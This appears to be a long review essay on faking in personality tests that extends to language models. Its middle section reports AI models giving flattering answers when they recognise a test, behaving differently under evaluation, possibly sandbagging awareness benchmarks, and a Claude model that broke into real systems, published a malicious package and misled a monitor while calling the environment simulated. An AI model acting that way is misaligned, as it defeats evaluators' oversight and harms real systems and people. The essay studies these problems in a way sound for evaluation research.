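Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, searched 40 years of published research and found that only about 12% of studies had tested real applicants and measured their performance later. Conscientiousness correlated with performance at 0.18 in 92 samples of employees and at 0.14 in 10 samples of applicants. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for applicants runs from 0.08 to 0.20, which is compatible with no drop in the correlation and with a drop as large as the one Speer and colleagues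 found. Watrin and colleagues also suspect that test companies withhold unfavourable results. If so, the true correlation for applicants may be lower than 0.14.

Loy and colleagues recommend that employers rely on low-stakes evidence only until they have data from real applicants. That seems sensible, although a small firm may never hire enough people to collect that data.

### Faking as a social skill

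Robert Hogan and his colleagues reject the idea that faking is an error. In their socioanalytic theory, as Tett and Simonet describe it, there is no reliably known true self to check answers against. People have an identity, which is how they want others to see them, and a reputation, which is how others do see them. Social skill turns identity into reputation. An applicant who can present a convincing identity on a questionnaire should be able to do the same with customers and managers, so an answer is valid if it matches the reputation the person later earns.

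Bernd Marcus's related theory splits the skill into working out what an employer wants and presenting oneself accordingly. Tett and Simonet cite evidence that people who are better at working out what an employer wants also perform better at work. Carver, McCurrach and Goffin's *Should Faking Ability on Pre-Employment Tests Be Reviled or Revered* ran a simulated hiring test with 347 working people and found that those who could fake well tended to have fewer of the attributes organisations dislike. But the study measured the ability to fake, and many people who could fake well may choose not to in a real application.

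An experiment with real pay gives this side better support. In *Valence, instrumentality, expectancy, and ability as determinants of faking* (2022), researchers gave online workers a personality test for research purposes and, three months later, invited them to apply for a well-paid job checking text for inconsistencies. The 201 people who applied took the test again, after reading that perfectionism was critical for selection. All of them got the job, and 189 did the work. Scores on this second test predicted job performance better among people who had faked a lot than among the rest. Those who most wanted the job faked more, and perhaps their eagerness also made them work harder.

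Even so, a test that predicts well among fakers may be unreliable for comparing them with honest applicants. In the worked example, every faker adds the same amount to their score, so the test ranks applicants perfectly within each group. The ranking errors come entirely from combining the two groups in one list.

Evidence from particular jobs is mixed. Tett and Simonet cite a 1998 study in which faking was associated with better sales performance, but a 2020 study of retail sales found no relationship, and the pharmaceutical salespeople who faked sold less well. Rosse and colleagues suggest that skill at giving pleasing answers may help in brief customer contacts but would be a serious fault in an auditor or bank examiner. Faking may also be linked to misconduct. In research by Peterson and colleagues (2011), applicants who faked more on a conscientiousness scale reported more counterproductive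 behaviour at work.

When faked scores predict performance, they may do so for the wrong reason. Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, ran an experiment with 652 online workers. They concluded that faking had artificially raised the criterion validity of ordinary rating scales (how well they predict outcomes) while lowering their construct validity (how well they measure the intended traits). Many of the outcomes were participants' own reports of their grades and conduct at work, so people who flattered themselves on the personality test may have done the same in those reports. Managers' ratings have a similar weakness. Tett and Simonet point out that someone skilled at managing impressions might work hard only when the boss is watching, or be good at explaining away failure.

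Employers may also be measuring the abilities that help people fake already, through other tests. Watrin and colleagues note that intelligence and social skills help people fake and are also related to job performance, which could explain why faked scores still predict performance at all. If so, a firm that also gives an intelligence test would get some of the same information twice, while learning less about conscientiousness. Watrin and colleagues found no studies of real applicants that measured both intelligence and conscientiousness, so we don't yet know how much a faked personality score adds to an intelligence test.

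## Do language models change their answers when they are assessed?

Language models do change their answers when they are assessed, but the evidence mixes three abilities or habits that need separate proof. Models can fake a personality test when a prompt tells them to. Many also describe themselves more favourably, without being told to, once they can tell that they are taking a personality test. Some models also behave differently on safety tests when they suspect they are being tested, though not always better. A model that fakes well on request may never do so unprompted, and it is possible for a model to recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

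### Faking on request

In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) had four chatbots fake two personality tests of the kind employers use, one that people find fairly easy to fake and one that they find harder. GPT-4 outscored 99.6% of a student sample on the easier test and 91.8% on the harder one. Most of the other chatbots matched or beat the students on the easier test but did poorly on the harder one. The researchers were worried about applicants who let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. Like experiments that instruct people to fake, theirs measured only the ability to fake.

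*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on the "Dark Triad" of traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsivity and lack of empathy). The questions came from TRAIT, a benchmark with about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. Each situation has four possible responses, two typical of a high scorer and two typical of a low scorer. A model's score is the share of its responses that are high-trait.

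The models answered the same items after five different introductions, none of which told them how to answer. The baseline introduction stated that the answers were private and that none was right or wrong. Two gave the model a reason to look good, either to get a job at a psychological treatment centre or to convince a court that it was ready to return to society. In the last two, dark traits could be useful. One described a senior job that involved restructuring an organisation at its employees' expense, and the other described a forensic examination in which signs of impairment might lead to treatment instead of prison.

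For the treatment centre job, most models lowered their scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all seven lowered their scores for psychopathy, though some of these scores were already near the minimum. The court setting had a weaker effect. For the restructuring job, most models raised their scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism, while the forensic examination gave mixed results. Popa and colleagues then explicitly told the models to project "a ruthless strategic profile", and most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. Explicit instructions to appear impaired in the forensic examination had a smaller effect, and GPT-4.1 often gave no usable answer, probably because of its safety mechanisms.

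The explicit version is close to telling the model which option to pick, so the large rise is unsurprising. The implicit versions are more informative because the models had to infer which answers suited each situation. But these prompts also give the model the role of a job candidate or a defendant, so a model that answers in character is following the prompt. Each setting had only one wording, so the difference between the job and court results could be partly due to phrasing. Popa and colleagues didn't test an explicit instruction to look good, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) includes in its experiment on forced-choice questions.

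### Drifting towards desirable answers

The best-known evidence that models describe themselves favorably without being told to comes from models of 2023 and early 2024. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions. Each batch started a new session, so the model couldn't see its answers from earlier batches. A personality test is hard to recognize from one question but obvious from twenty. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale.

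| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The rise in conscientiousness is about three times the average gap between job applicants and other people. All eight models' scores moved in the desirable direction, by between 0.18 and 1.06 human standard deviations, when the batch grew from one question to ten. The shift persisted when the questions were paraphrased or randomly ordered. Reversing every item reduced it by about half, so a tendency to agree with everything can't fully explain it.

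Salecha and colleagues attribute the drift to the models recognising the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five random questions more than 90% of the time, against 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answer to a single question shifted about as much as when it answered five questions at a time. This counts against the idea that longer prompts alone cause the drift. However, recognition doesn't predict the size of the drift well. Claude 3 Opus moved only slightly more than GPT-3.5 (0.62 standard deviations against 0.48).

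Another problem with the baseline is that GPT-4's answers to single questions averaged between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the neutral midpoint of 3. A model given no sign of a question's purpose may give a noncommittal answer, and a fuller questionnaire may prompt it to describe a definite character. The shift would then be real, but the single-question answers would not be an honest baseline like a job applicant's private answers.

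In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four OpenAI models to answer questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle as a random member of the public. The models saw the items either one at a time or all together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, answers were healthier when the items came together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but its alcohol score rose from 2.5 to 5.2.

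O'Malley lists other possible causes besides recognition of a test. A full questionnaire may set a clinical tone, or its mixture of items may pull the answers towards the middle of the scale. A shift towards desirable answers also need not make them less accurate. In the human norms printed alongside the results, the general population averages about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so 17.5 is a poor estimate for a random member of the public and 5.6 is a better one. All 14 of the "desirable" shifts brought the model's average closer to the published human mean. O'Malley doesn't test the differences from the human means statistically, because the norms come from particular populations.

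Newer models still describe themselves favourably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averages 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human means of 3.55 and 3.04. Its extraversion, at 3.10, is close to the human mean of 3.18. But a flattering score from one setting isn't evidence of distortion without a score from another setting to compare it with. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review, describes a more telling contrast, in which models that avoid claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, in direct self-reports reveal them when the question is indirect and set in a context.

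### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

A personality questionnaire is easy to spot. Safety evaluations are more varied, and some imitate ordinary work, so researchers have to measure how often models recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show a model the record of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. They ask the model several such questions about each of 746 records and score each record by the share of "evaluation" answers.

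The usual summary of these scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models in the benchmark ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The AUROC depends only on how the records are ranked, so it doesn't change if the question raises a model's suspicion of every record equally, but it is biased if the question raises suspicion of some records more than others.

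Li and colleagues found two other sources of bias. The first is the model that produced the records of real use. Every judge rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those from other models, and which model produced a record explained 11% of the variation in scores. A careless choice of records can therefore change which model appears most aware. The second is the wording of the question. GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind some benchmark tasks, but usually did when asked about their origin. A fixed set of questions understated some models' AUROC by as much as 0.08, so the benchmark uses questions selected separately for each model.

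Even with these corrections, the benchmark measures what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted. It also relies on the model answering honestly. A model could hide its awareness by failing the benchmark on purpose, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested for this.

Models can also recognise tests without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text. The text showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned suspecting a test in roughly 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation. Because these figures come from different tests, the gap between them only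 suggests that models recognise tests more often than they mention it.

Models whose weights anyone can download are weaker at recognizing when they are being evaluated. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of these models, mostly small, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, below the 0.819 that people achieved in an earlier study. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

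Much of this apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format of prompts independently of their purpose, so that some real requests looked like test items and some test items looked casual, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. One version of Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. The models still contained information about the context that their answers didn't reflect, because a simple classifier trained on their internal activity could tell tests from real requests almost perfectly even after rewording had made the answers unreliable.

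### What recognition does to behaviour

Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests when nothing was added to them. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models simply behaved better in tests, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Both additions may simply have signalled that the answer mattered.

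Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect in a few mid-sized models, and raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one of them. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of tasks framed as real and 10.7% of the same tasks framed as hypothetical. Its compliance hardly changed, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Across the 37 models, those that were better at recognising tests tended to be less swayed by the framing of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79). Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it evidently have to be measured separately.

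The kind of test a model suspects also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied the chain of thought, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers, of Qwen3-32B. They collected 500 responses to each of 55 harmful requests that often made the model mention a test. Sometimes the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability, for example to follow complicated instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its safety limits. Averaged across requests, it complied 57% of the time when it suspected an ability test and 25% when it suspected a safety test.

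Some requests may prompt both a particular suspicion and a particular answer, so the researchers also inserted suspicions themselves. They took responses whose reasoning didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a suspicion of being tested, and had the model continue 50 times. Ten of the 11 inserted sentences shifted compliance in the expected direction. Compliance differed by 22 percentage points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern. The requests were all adversarial and chosen because they provoked suspicion, so the size of the effect on other requests is unknown.

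OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran a similar intervention on covert behaviour, such as withholding information that matters to the task. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that suppressing the model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while introducing reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. OpenAI had trained the model to behave less covertly. The training reduced covert behaviour, but it also made the model more aware of its situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test, and that part would disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

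Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure of the gap, the evaluation differential:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

The differential (ED) is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In an invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer accepts anything up to 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, then ED = −0.20 and the rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use. More test runs would only make the 5% estimate more precise. To estimate the differential, evaluators need to set the same tasks under conditions that closely resemble real use, which is hard to do when the model is capable. The OpenAI and Apollo experiment removed one cue, the model's reasoning about tests, but the tasks were still test scenarios.

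### When the supposed simulation is real

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse, because harm in a simulation seems to have no victims. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

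In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the explanation, but by September it thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards a conclusion that let it continue with the task.

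The evidence for this change of mind came from replaying parts of the incident. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening it should have had more effect, so the stated belief looks at least partly like a justification. It also misled a monitoring system, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

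The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An internal research model first decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that incident, the model usually carried on.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training. However, in a small number of training tasks on mock websites, Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds, correct in those tasks, that nothing was real. Anthropic suggests that because many training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards concluding that a situation is simulated whenever they are unsure. A safety test that a model recognises can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it. In Anthropic's later simulated version of the incident,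 newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### Is "faking" the right word?

Faking requires a motive, and much of this evidence has a simpler explanation in how models are trained. Late in training, people compare a model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports that Salecha and his co-authors think this step is the likely source of the bias. People tend to prefer calm, friendly, diligent answers, so a model trained on their choices will also produce such answers on a questionnaire, even without a motive to fake. Popa and colleagues likewise conclude that their results do not reflect intentional impression management.

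This explanation fits especially well with a finding in *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023), where ChatGPT judged other people's personalities from their writing and gave them socially desirable scores as well, even though this does nothing for the model's own image. The paper speculates that the cause could be a naive error or an attempt to please the user, but it also points to training on human feedback. The first two possibilities are close to Paulhus's distinction between self-deception and impression management.

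But a general preference for pleasant answers would not explain why models become more Machiavellian when the job is to cut staff, or why Mythos 5, when questioned about its attack, was readier to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. That sensitivity to an audience resembles impression management in people. Qwen3-32B's behaviour also fits a motive to score well, since it complied when it suspected an ability test and refused when it suspected a safety test.

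Training could still produce all three patterns without a motive. Human writing is full of ambitious candidates and guarded witnesses, and a model can reproduce how such people talk. It can also learn that refusals usually follow mentions of safety tests. But training might also produce a system that chooses its answers for their consequences, so explaining the patterns by training doesn't rule out a motive. An experiment could help to distinguish these possibilities by keeping the role and the wording fixed and changing only the consequences of each answer. If a model gave whichever answer was rewarded, even an unusual or unattractive one, "faking" would be a reasonable description. Popa and colleagues changed the role and the consequences together, so their results can't show whether the models had a motive.

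For most of these findings, "response distortion" is the safer term, though even that assumes there is an accurate answer to depart from. Vishwarupe and colleagues avoid the question by treating the test context as another input that affects behaviour. This is enough to decide whether a test result can be trusted, since a difference between behaviour in testing and in use is equally misleading whatever causes it. It helps less in predicting what happens after evaluators change the test. A habit triggered by a benchmark's appearance should weaken when the benchmark looks different, whereas a model pursuing a goal would have reason to look for new signs that it is being tested.

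## Do warnings make respondents more honest?

Warnings lower personality scores somewhat, but the evidence that they make answers more accurate is much weaker. Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2025) pooled 34 results and found an average effect of d = 0.31 (*Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests*). The effect was weakest in recruitment settings, the ones employers care about. Part of the drop seems to come from honest people who become too modest. Language models also change their behaviour when a prompt mentions an observer, but that change is even harder to interpret as honesty.

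### Threats, advice and appeals

Liu (2020) explains in *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?* that the traditional warning has two components. The identification component tells applicants that the test can detect faking, and the consequence component tells them what will happen to anyone caught. Dwight and Donovan (2003) used both in an influential experiment. They told participants that some questions were there to identify fakers and that distorted self-descriptions could invalidate their results.

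Other warnings appeal to the applicant's own interests. Lammers (2017), in *I Warned You!*, calls these job-fit warnings. They tell applicants that faking may put them in a job that doesn't suit them, and one version listed stress, emotional exhaustion and physical illness among the results. Others appeal to conscience or to what other people would approve of.

The traditional warning relies on deterrence, so its effect depends on what applicants believe about detection and what they stand to lose. Let h be an applicant's chance of getting the job with honest answers, f the chance with faked answers that nobody detects, and p the applicant's own estimate of the risk of detection. If the employer disqualifies everyone it catches, faking pays when

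(1 − p) × f > h, or p < 1 − h/f

If faking would raise a weak candidate's chance of a job from 10% to 25%, faking is worthwhile unless the candidate puts the risk of detection above 60%. For a strong candidate, who could go from 50% to 60%, the threshold is only 17%. Disqualification is therefore a poor deterrent for the people with most reason to fake, because they would probably not have got the job anyway. The formula also shows that people are deterred only if they believe they might be caught and would face a penalty if they were.

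Few applicants calculate like this, and many have moral views about faking. Lammers cites research by McFarland and Ryan (2006) in which attitudes towards faking explained 45 to 55% of the variation in people's intentions to fake, while confidence in their ability to fake successfully explained only 13 to 14%. Lammers therefore expected job-fit warnings, which aim to change attitudes, to work better than threats. The two were about equally effective, and a warning that combined them worked slightly better than either alone. The threats appeared to work as deterrence theory predicts, by making people less confident that they could fake without getting caught.

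Warnings may also influence people who have already cheated on another test. Liu studied 733 applicants to graduate programmes at a Chinese university who had taken a national entrance examination before a personality test. The applicants Liu identified as having cheated in the examination responded to a warning on the personality test much as the others did.

### How much scores fall

Dwight and Donovan pooled ten earlier results and found that warned people scored lower by an average of d = 0.23. They then compared several warnings in their own experiment, and the one that mentioned both detection and consequences worked best. Lammers reports that people who read this warning scored lower than unwarned people on 11 of 12 personality scales, by between 0.12 and 0.75 standard deviations. They also reported less faking (d = 0.26), but they had just read that faking might invalidate their results,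 which gave them a reason not to admit to it.

Moon and colleagues grouped warnings by whether they target people's ability, motivation or opportunity to fake. Warnings that target all three had the largest average effect, 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.47). This overlaps heavily with the interval for all warnings together (0.23 to 0.39), so the wording may matter less than the setting. Results varied so much between studies that Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some contexts.

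An effect of 0.31 would remove about two thirds of the usual 0.45 gap in conscientiousness scores between applicants and other people. But much of the evidence comes from students imagining they are applying for a job, who have little to lose by obeying a warning, while a real applicant may lose the job.

Feeney, Goffin and Beshai (2023), in *Applicant faking warnings*, got closer to real conditions by advertising a remote customer service job that didn't exist to 534 online workers, who believed it was real. Those who wanted the job described themselves more favourably than those who didn't, and less favourably when they retook the test after learning that the job wasn't real. None of the researchers' new warnings, which were based on accountability and morality, reduced faking. This result is hard to dismiss because the study had both a real motive to fake and an honest baseline, but it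 doesn't rule out a small benefit. With 100 people in each of two conditions, a simple comparison would detect a true effect of 0.2 less than a third of the time.

An older experiment with real applicants was more encouraging. Kluger and Colella (1993), in *Beyond the Mean Bias*, randomly warned 214 of 429 applicants for a nurse's assistant position before they answered questions about their background. On questions where the best answer was obvious, the warning made the average answer less extreme and answers more varied, which would be expected if fewer people were choosing the same ideal answer. On questions where the best answer wasn't obvious, the warning didn't change the averages but made answers less varied, perhaps because unwarned fakers had guessed differently about which answer was best.

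The largest study followed 32,311 applicants for managerial jobs at an American retailer. Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011), in *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking*, found that some applicants answered every item with a 1 or a 5, the two ends of the scale. This became more common over time among the firm's own employees but not among outsiders, which suggests that employees were passing on a tip. After a year the retailer added a pop-up warning. According to NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012), the warning appeared when someone gave only extreme answers on the first page, and fewer people then finished the test with only extreme answers. The study compares periods before and after the warning was added, not randomly assigned groups, so other changes at the firm could have contributed. Someone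 who sees the pop-up can also avoid triggering it again by ticking a few fours, without necessarily answering more honestly.

### Warning suspects midway

Such a pop-up gives the suspected faker a second chance. *Testing the Efficacy of a New Procedure for Reducing Faking* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2012) presents a procedure based on that idea. According to The Plainsman's *Lying to get the job just got harder* (2013), applicants complete nearly a quarter of the test, and a computer then checks whether their answers are too good to be plausible. If they are, the applicant sees a warning and can start again. A mistaken warning harms an honest applicant much less than disqualification would.

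Fan and colleagues tried the procedure on 157 people competing for 10 staff positions at a Chinese university. Only the suspected fakers saw the warning, and everyone else saw a neutral message. An employer would use the procedure this way, but the warning's effect is then hard to measure, because regression to the mean would lower very high scores on a second attempt even without a warning. A second study, of 386 students applying to join a popular student organisation, avoided this problem by assigning the warning at random. The researchers concluded that the procedure showed some promise but raised several practical issues.

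In *The role of emotions as mechanisms of mid-test warning messages*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment with 1,447 applicants to graduate school. They randomly assigned applicants to see either a warning or a neutral message during the admissions test. Six months later, the same people took a parallel version of the test for their own development, which gave the researchers a baseline. The warning made fakers' scores more accurate, and guilt explained the improvement. Among people who hadn't been faking, fear led to overcorrection. Each emotion's role is less certain than the effects of the message, because the researchers measured emotions only after the test.

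### When a lower score is a worse one

Overcorrection matters because most studies judge a warning by how far average scores fall. Suppose that 40% of applicants exaggerate by one standard deviation and a warning lowers the average by 0.3. Two different changes could produce that same drop. The fakers may have cut their exaggeration by 0.75 while everyone else answered as before, which would leave the fakers with an unfair advantage of only 0.25. Or everyone may have dropped by 0.3, in which case the fakers keep their full advantage and the honest applicants look worse than they are.

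Su (2016), in *Warning Against Faking*, argues that researchers should check whether a warning reduces faking and whether it has other effects. In Su's first study, 190 online workers took a personality test as if applying to be a retail salesperson. Some read a warning, and some could win $20 for the highest score. The warning lowered agreeableness by 0.44 standard deviations, but warned people admitted to as much faking as unwarned people did, even though Su used the randomised response technique to protect them. With fewer than 50 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest fall in faking. The prize had no significant effect on any trait. This is harder for defenders of warnings to explain, because the warning lowered a score that the incentive had not detectably raised. Across three studies, neither weaker motivation nor less admitted exaggeration fully explained the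 effect of warnings on scores.

Observers' ratings offer another way to check whether warnings make people more honest. HR Tests' *Warning* (2008), a blog post on personnel testing, describes an experiment that compared 464 people's self-descriptions with observers' ratings. Warned participants scored lower on some traits, but the post treats the results as further evidence that warnings may not solve the problem of faking. Vrbka's *Keeping Honest* (2015) looked at people with no incentive to fake. They tended to lower their scores after a warning, but the result was not statistically significant, and the whole experiment had 197 participants.

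A warning might still be worthwhile if it made scores predict performance better. Zheng (2015), in *Testing the Effectiveness and Psychology of Different Types of Pre-warnings*, gave 182 students one of several warnings and found no change in criterion validity. This is weak evidence either way, because faking lowers a test's correlation with performance by roughly 0.05 to 0.08, and an experiment would need about 6,000 people in each condition to detect a gain of 0.05 reliably.

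A warning can also change what an item measures. Su cites DuVernet and colleagues (2014), who found that people with the same level of a trait answered some items differently after a warning. For the earlier item "I always finish what I start" (a = 1.5, b = −0.7), a person of average conscientiousness has a 74% chance of agreeing. If a warning makes people wary of the word "always" and moves b to 0, that chance falls to 50%. When only some items change in this way, the correlations between items and between traits can change too, and norms from unwarned people no longer fit. In *Impact of a mid-test warning on the personality-cognitive ability relationship*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2021) raise the concern that faking may take more thought after a warning, since the applicant has to look good without looking suspicious, and that this could tie personality scores to intelligence.

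A warning may sometimes even encourage people to make themselves look good. Clifford and Jerit (2015) tested four messages meant to make people pay attention to an online survey. Three of them worked, but there was some evidence that the messages also led certain types of people to give more socially desirable answers. People who know someone is checking on them may think harder about the impression they make.

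### Applicants' reactions and the ethics of bluffing

Threats also make the test more unpleasant. In Li, Fan and colleagues' experiment, the warning made both fakers and honest applicants angry, and they judged the test less fair as a result. Zheng found that warning students about detection and punishment made them more anxious. Applicants in Lammers's research reacted much better to a positive message about finding a suitable job, and adding that message to a threat made them react less negatively. Since honest applicants read the warning too, a firm may put off the people it most wants to hire by threatening applicants.

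A more basic problem with warning applicants that fakers can be identified is that the claim is often untrue. *Faking in Self-Report Personality Scales* (Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler, 2025) concludes that after more than a century of trying, researchers still have no way to detect faking with high accuracy. It also analyses 533 accounts of how people had faked in experiments, some of which describe steps to avoid detection. An employer who claims to be able to identify fakers is therefore exaggerating. The bluff may work for a while, but advice about a test can spread quickly, as it did among the retailer's employees, and a threat that nobody carries out will eventually stop working.

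Employers have an obligation to protect honest applicants from those who cheat, and a truthful warning can help them meet it. A firm can say that it will ask about some answers at interview, as long as it does so. Job-fit warnings, which tell applicants that accurate answers are in their own interest, avoid false claims about detection. They can still be untrue, because someone who has been out of work for a year may be better off in an unsuitable job than in none.

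### Warning a language model

A language model has no job to lose, so a threat can deter it only if it tries to avoid some outcome, such as retraining. But a statement about monitoring could change the model's answers simply by hinting at which answer the tester wants or suggesting that the matter is serious. Nayan and colleagues' experiment fits these simpler explanations better, since telling models that a situation was real reduced harmful compliance about as much as telling them that a grader would assess the response.

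Monitoring may also make a model less candid. Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when promised privacy, and the randomised response technique relies on the same tendency in people. A promise of privacy may therefore get more truthful answers than a threat when the questions are about what a model has done. But the die in a randomised response survey does protect the respondent, whereas a promise of privacy to a model is false if the developer later shares the transcript.

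In behavioural tests, a warning can change the behaviour being measured. If an applicant admits after a warning to leaving jobs half done, the admission describes conduct elsewhere that the warning hasn't changed. In a safety test, the model's response is the conduct that evaluators want to know about. If the model refuses a harmful request because it expects a grader to read the answer, the refusal shows how it behaves when it expects a grader. That result applies to ordinary use only if the model believes that someone is watching there too. Otherwise, the warning has made the result look better but less useful for predicting how the model will behave in ordinary use.

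Evaluators can learn more by varying the statement than by adding a warning to every test. They could give a model the same tasks with a statement that the session is monitored, a statement that it is not, and an equally serious statement about something else. A difference between the first two would show that the model behaves differently when it expects to be monitored, and the third would help separate this from a general response to serious language. If all three gave the same result, the model might be indifferent to monitoring, or it might not believe the statements. A developer that monitors its models in use could include the same true statement both in tests and in use. The test result with the warning would then be the relevant one, as long as the model believed the statement in both settings.

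## Can validity scales identify who is faking?

Validity scales can pick out people who answer carelessly or contradict themselves, but they are poor at identifying which job applicants are faking. Unusually honest and conscientious people also agree with the items meant to expose liars, so any cut-off score flags some of them along with some fakers. Researchers have built similar checks for language models. These detect models whose answers carry no information, but they would miss a model that distorted its answers intelligently.

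### What the scales count

Employers and researchers who try to detect faking mostly use scales of good conduct, but test developers have produced several other kinds. The table's examples for the MMPI scales are invented in the style of the original items.

| Scale | Example | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lie (MMPI L), Marlowe-Crowne | "I have never been late for anything" | Claiming virtues that few people have |
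| Defensiveness (MMPI K) | "I hardly ever worry about money" | Denying ordinary weaknesses |
| Infrequency (MMPI F) | "Strangers put thoughts into my head" | Reporting problems that hardly anyone reports |
| Variable inconsistency (VRIN) | "I sleep well" and "My sleep refreshes me" | Agreeing with one and rejecting the other |
| Fixed responding (TRIN) | "I am usually cheerful" and "I am usually gloomy" | Giving the same answer to both |
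| Impression management (BIDR) | "I don't gossip about other people's business" | Strong claims of good conduct |
| Overclaiming | "Randel herb" | Claiming to know things that do not exist |

The Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960 has 33 true-or-false statements. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR) has 40 statements, only some of which measure impression management. Both assume that a person may have one or two rare virtues but hardly anyone has them all. The MMPI's K scale is meant to detect subtler denial than its Lie scale. A high F score can mean that someone is exaggerating an illness or answering at random, so it does little to detect an applicant who wants to look good. VRIN and TRIN detect carelessness and automatic agreement, so they miss a faker who reads the questions and answers consistently.

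Overclaiming questionnaires do without self-description. Hoffmann, Diedenhofen and Müller (2022), in *The utility of overclaiming questionnaires depends on the fit between test content and application context*, asked people to rate how well they knew 42 terms on a seven-point scale. Thirty terms were real, such as "Oxymoron", and 12 were invented, such as "Randel herb". For each point on the scale, let H be the share of real terms that a person rates above it, and FA the share of invented terms. Then

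bias = (z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

where z turns a share into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. The final score is the average over six such points. At a single point, someone who claims 18 real terms and one invented term gets −0.56, and someone who claims 24 and three gets 0.08.

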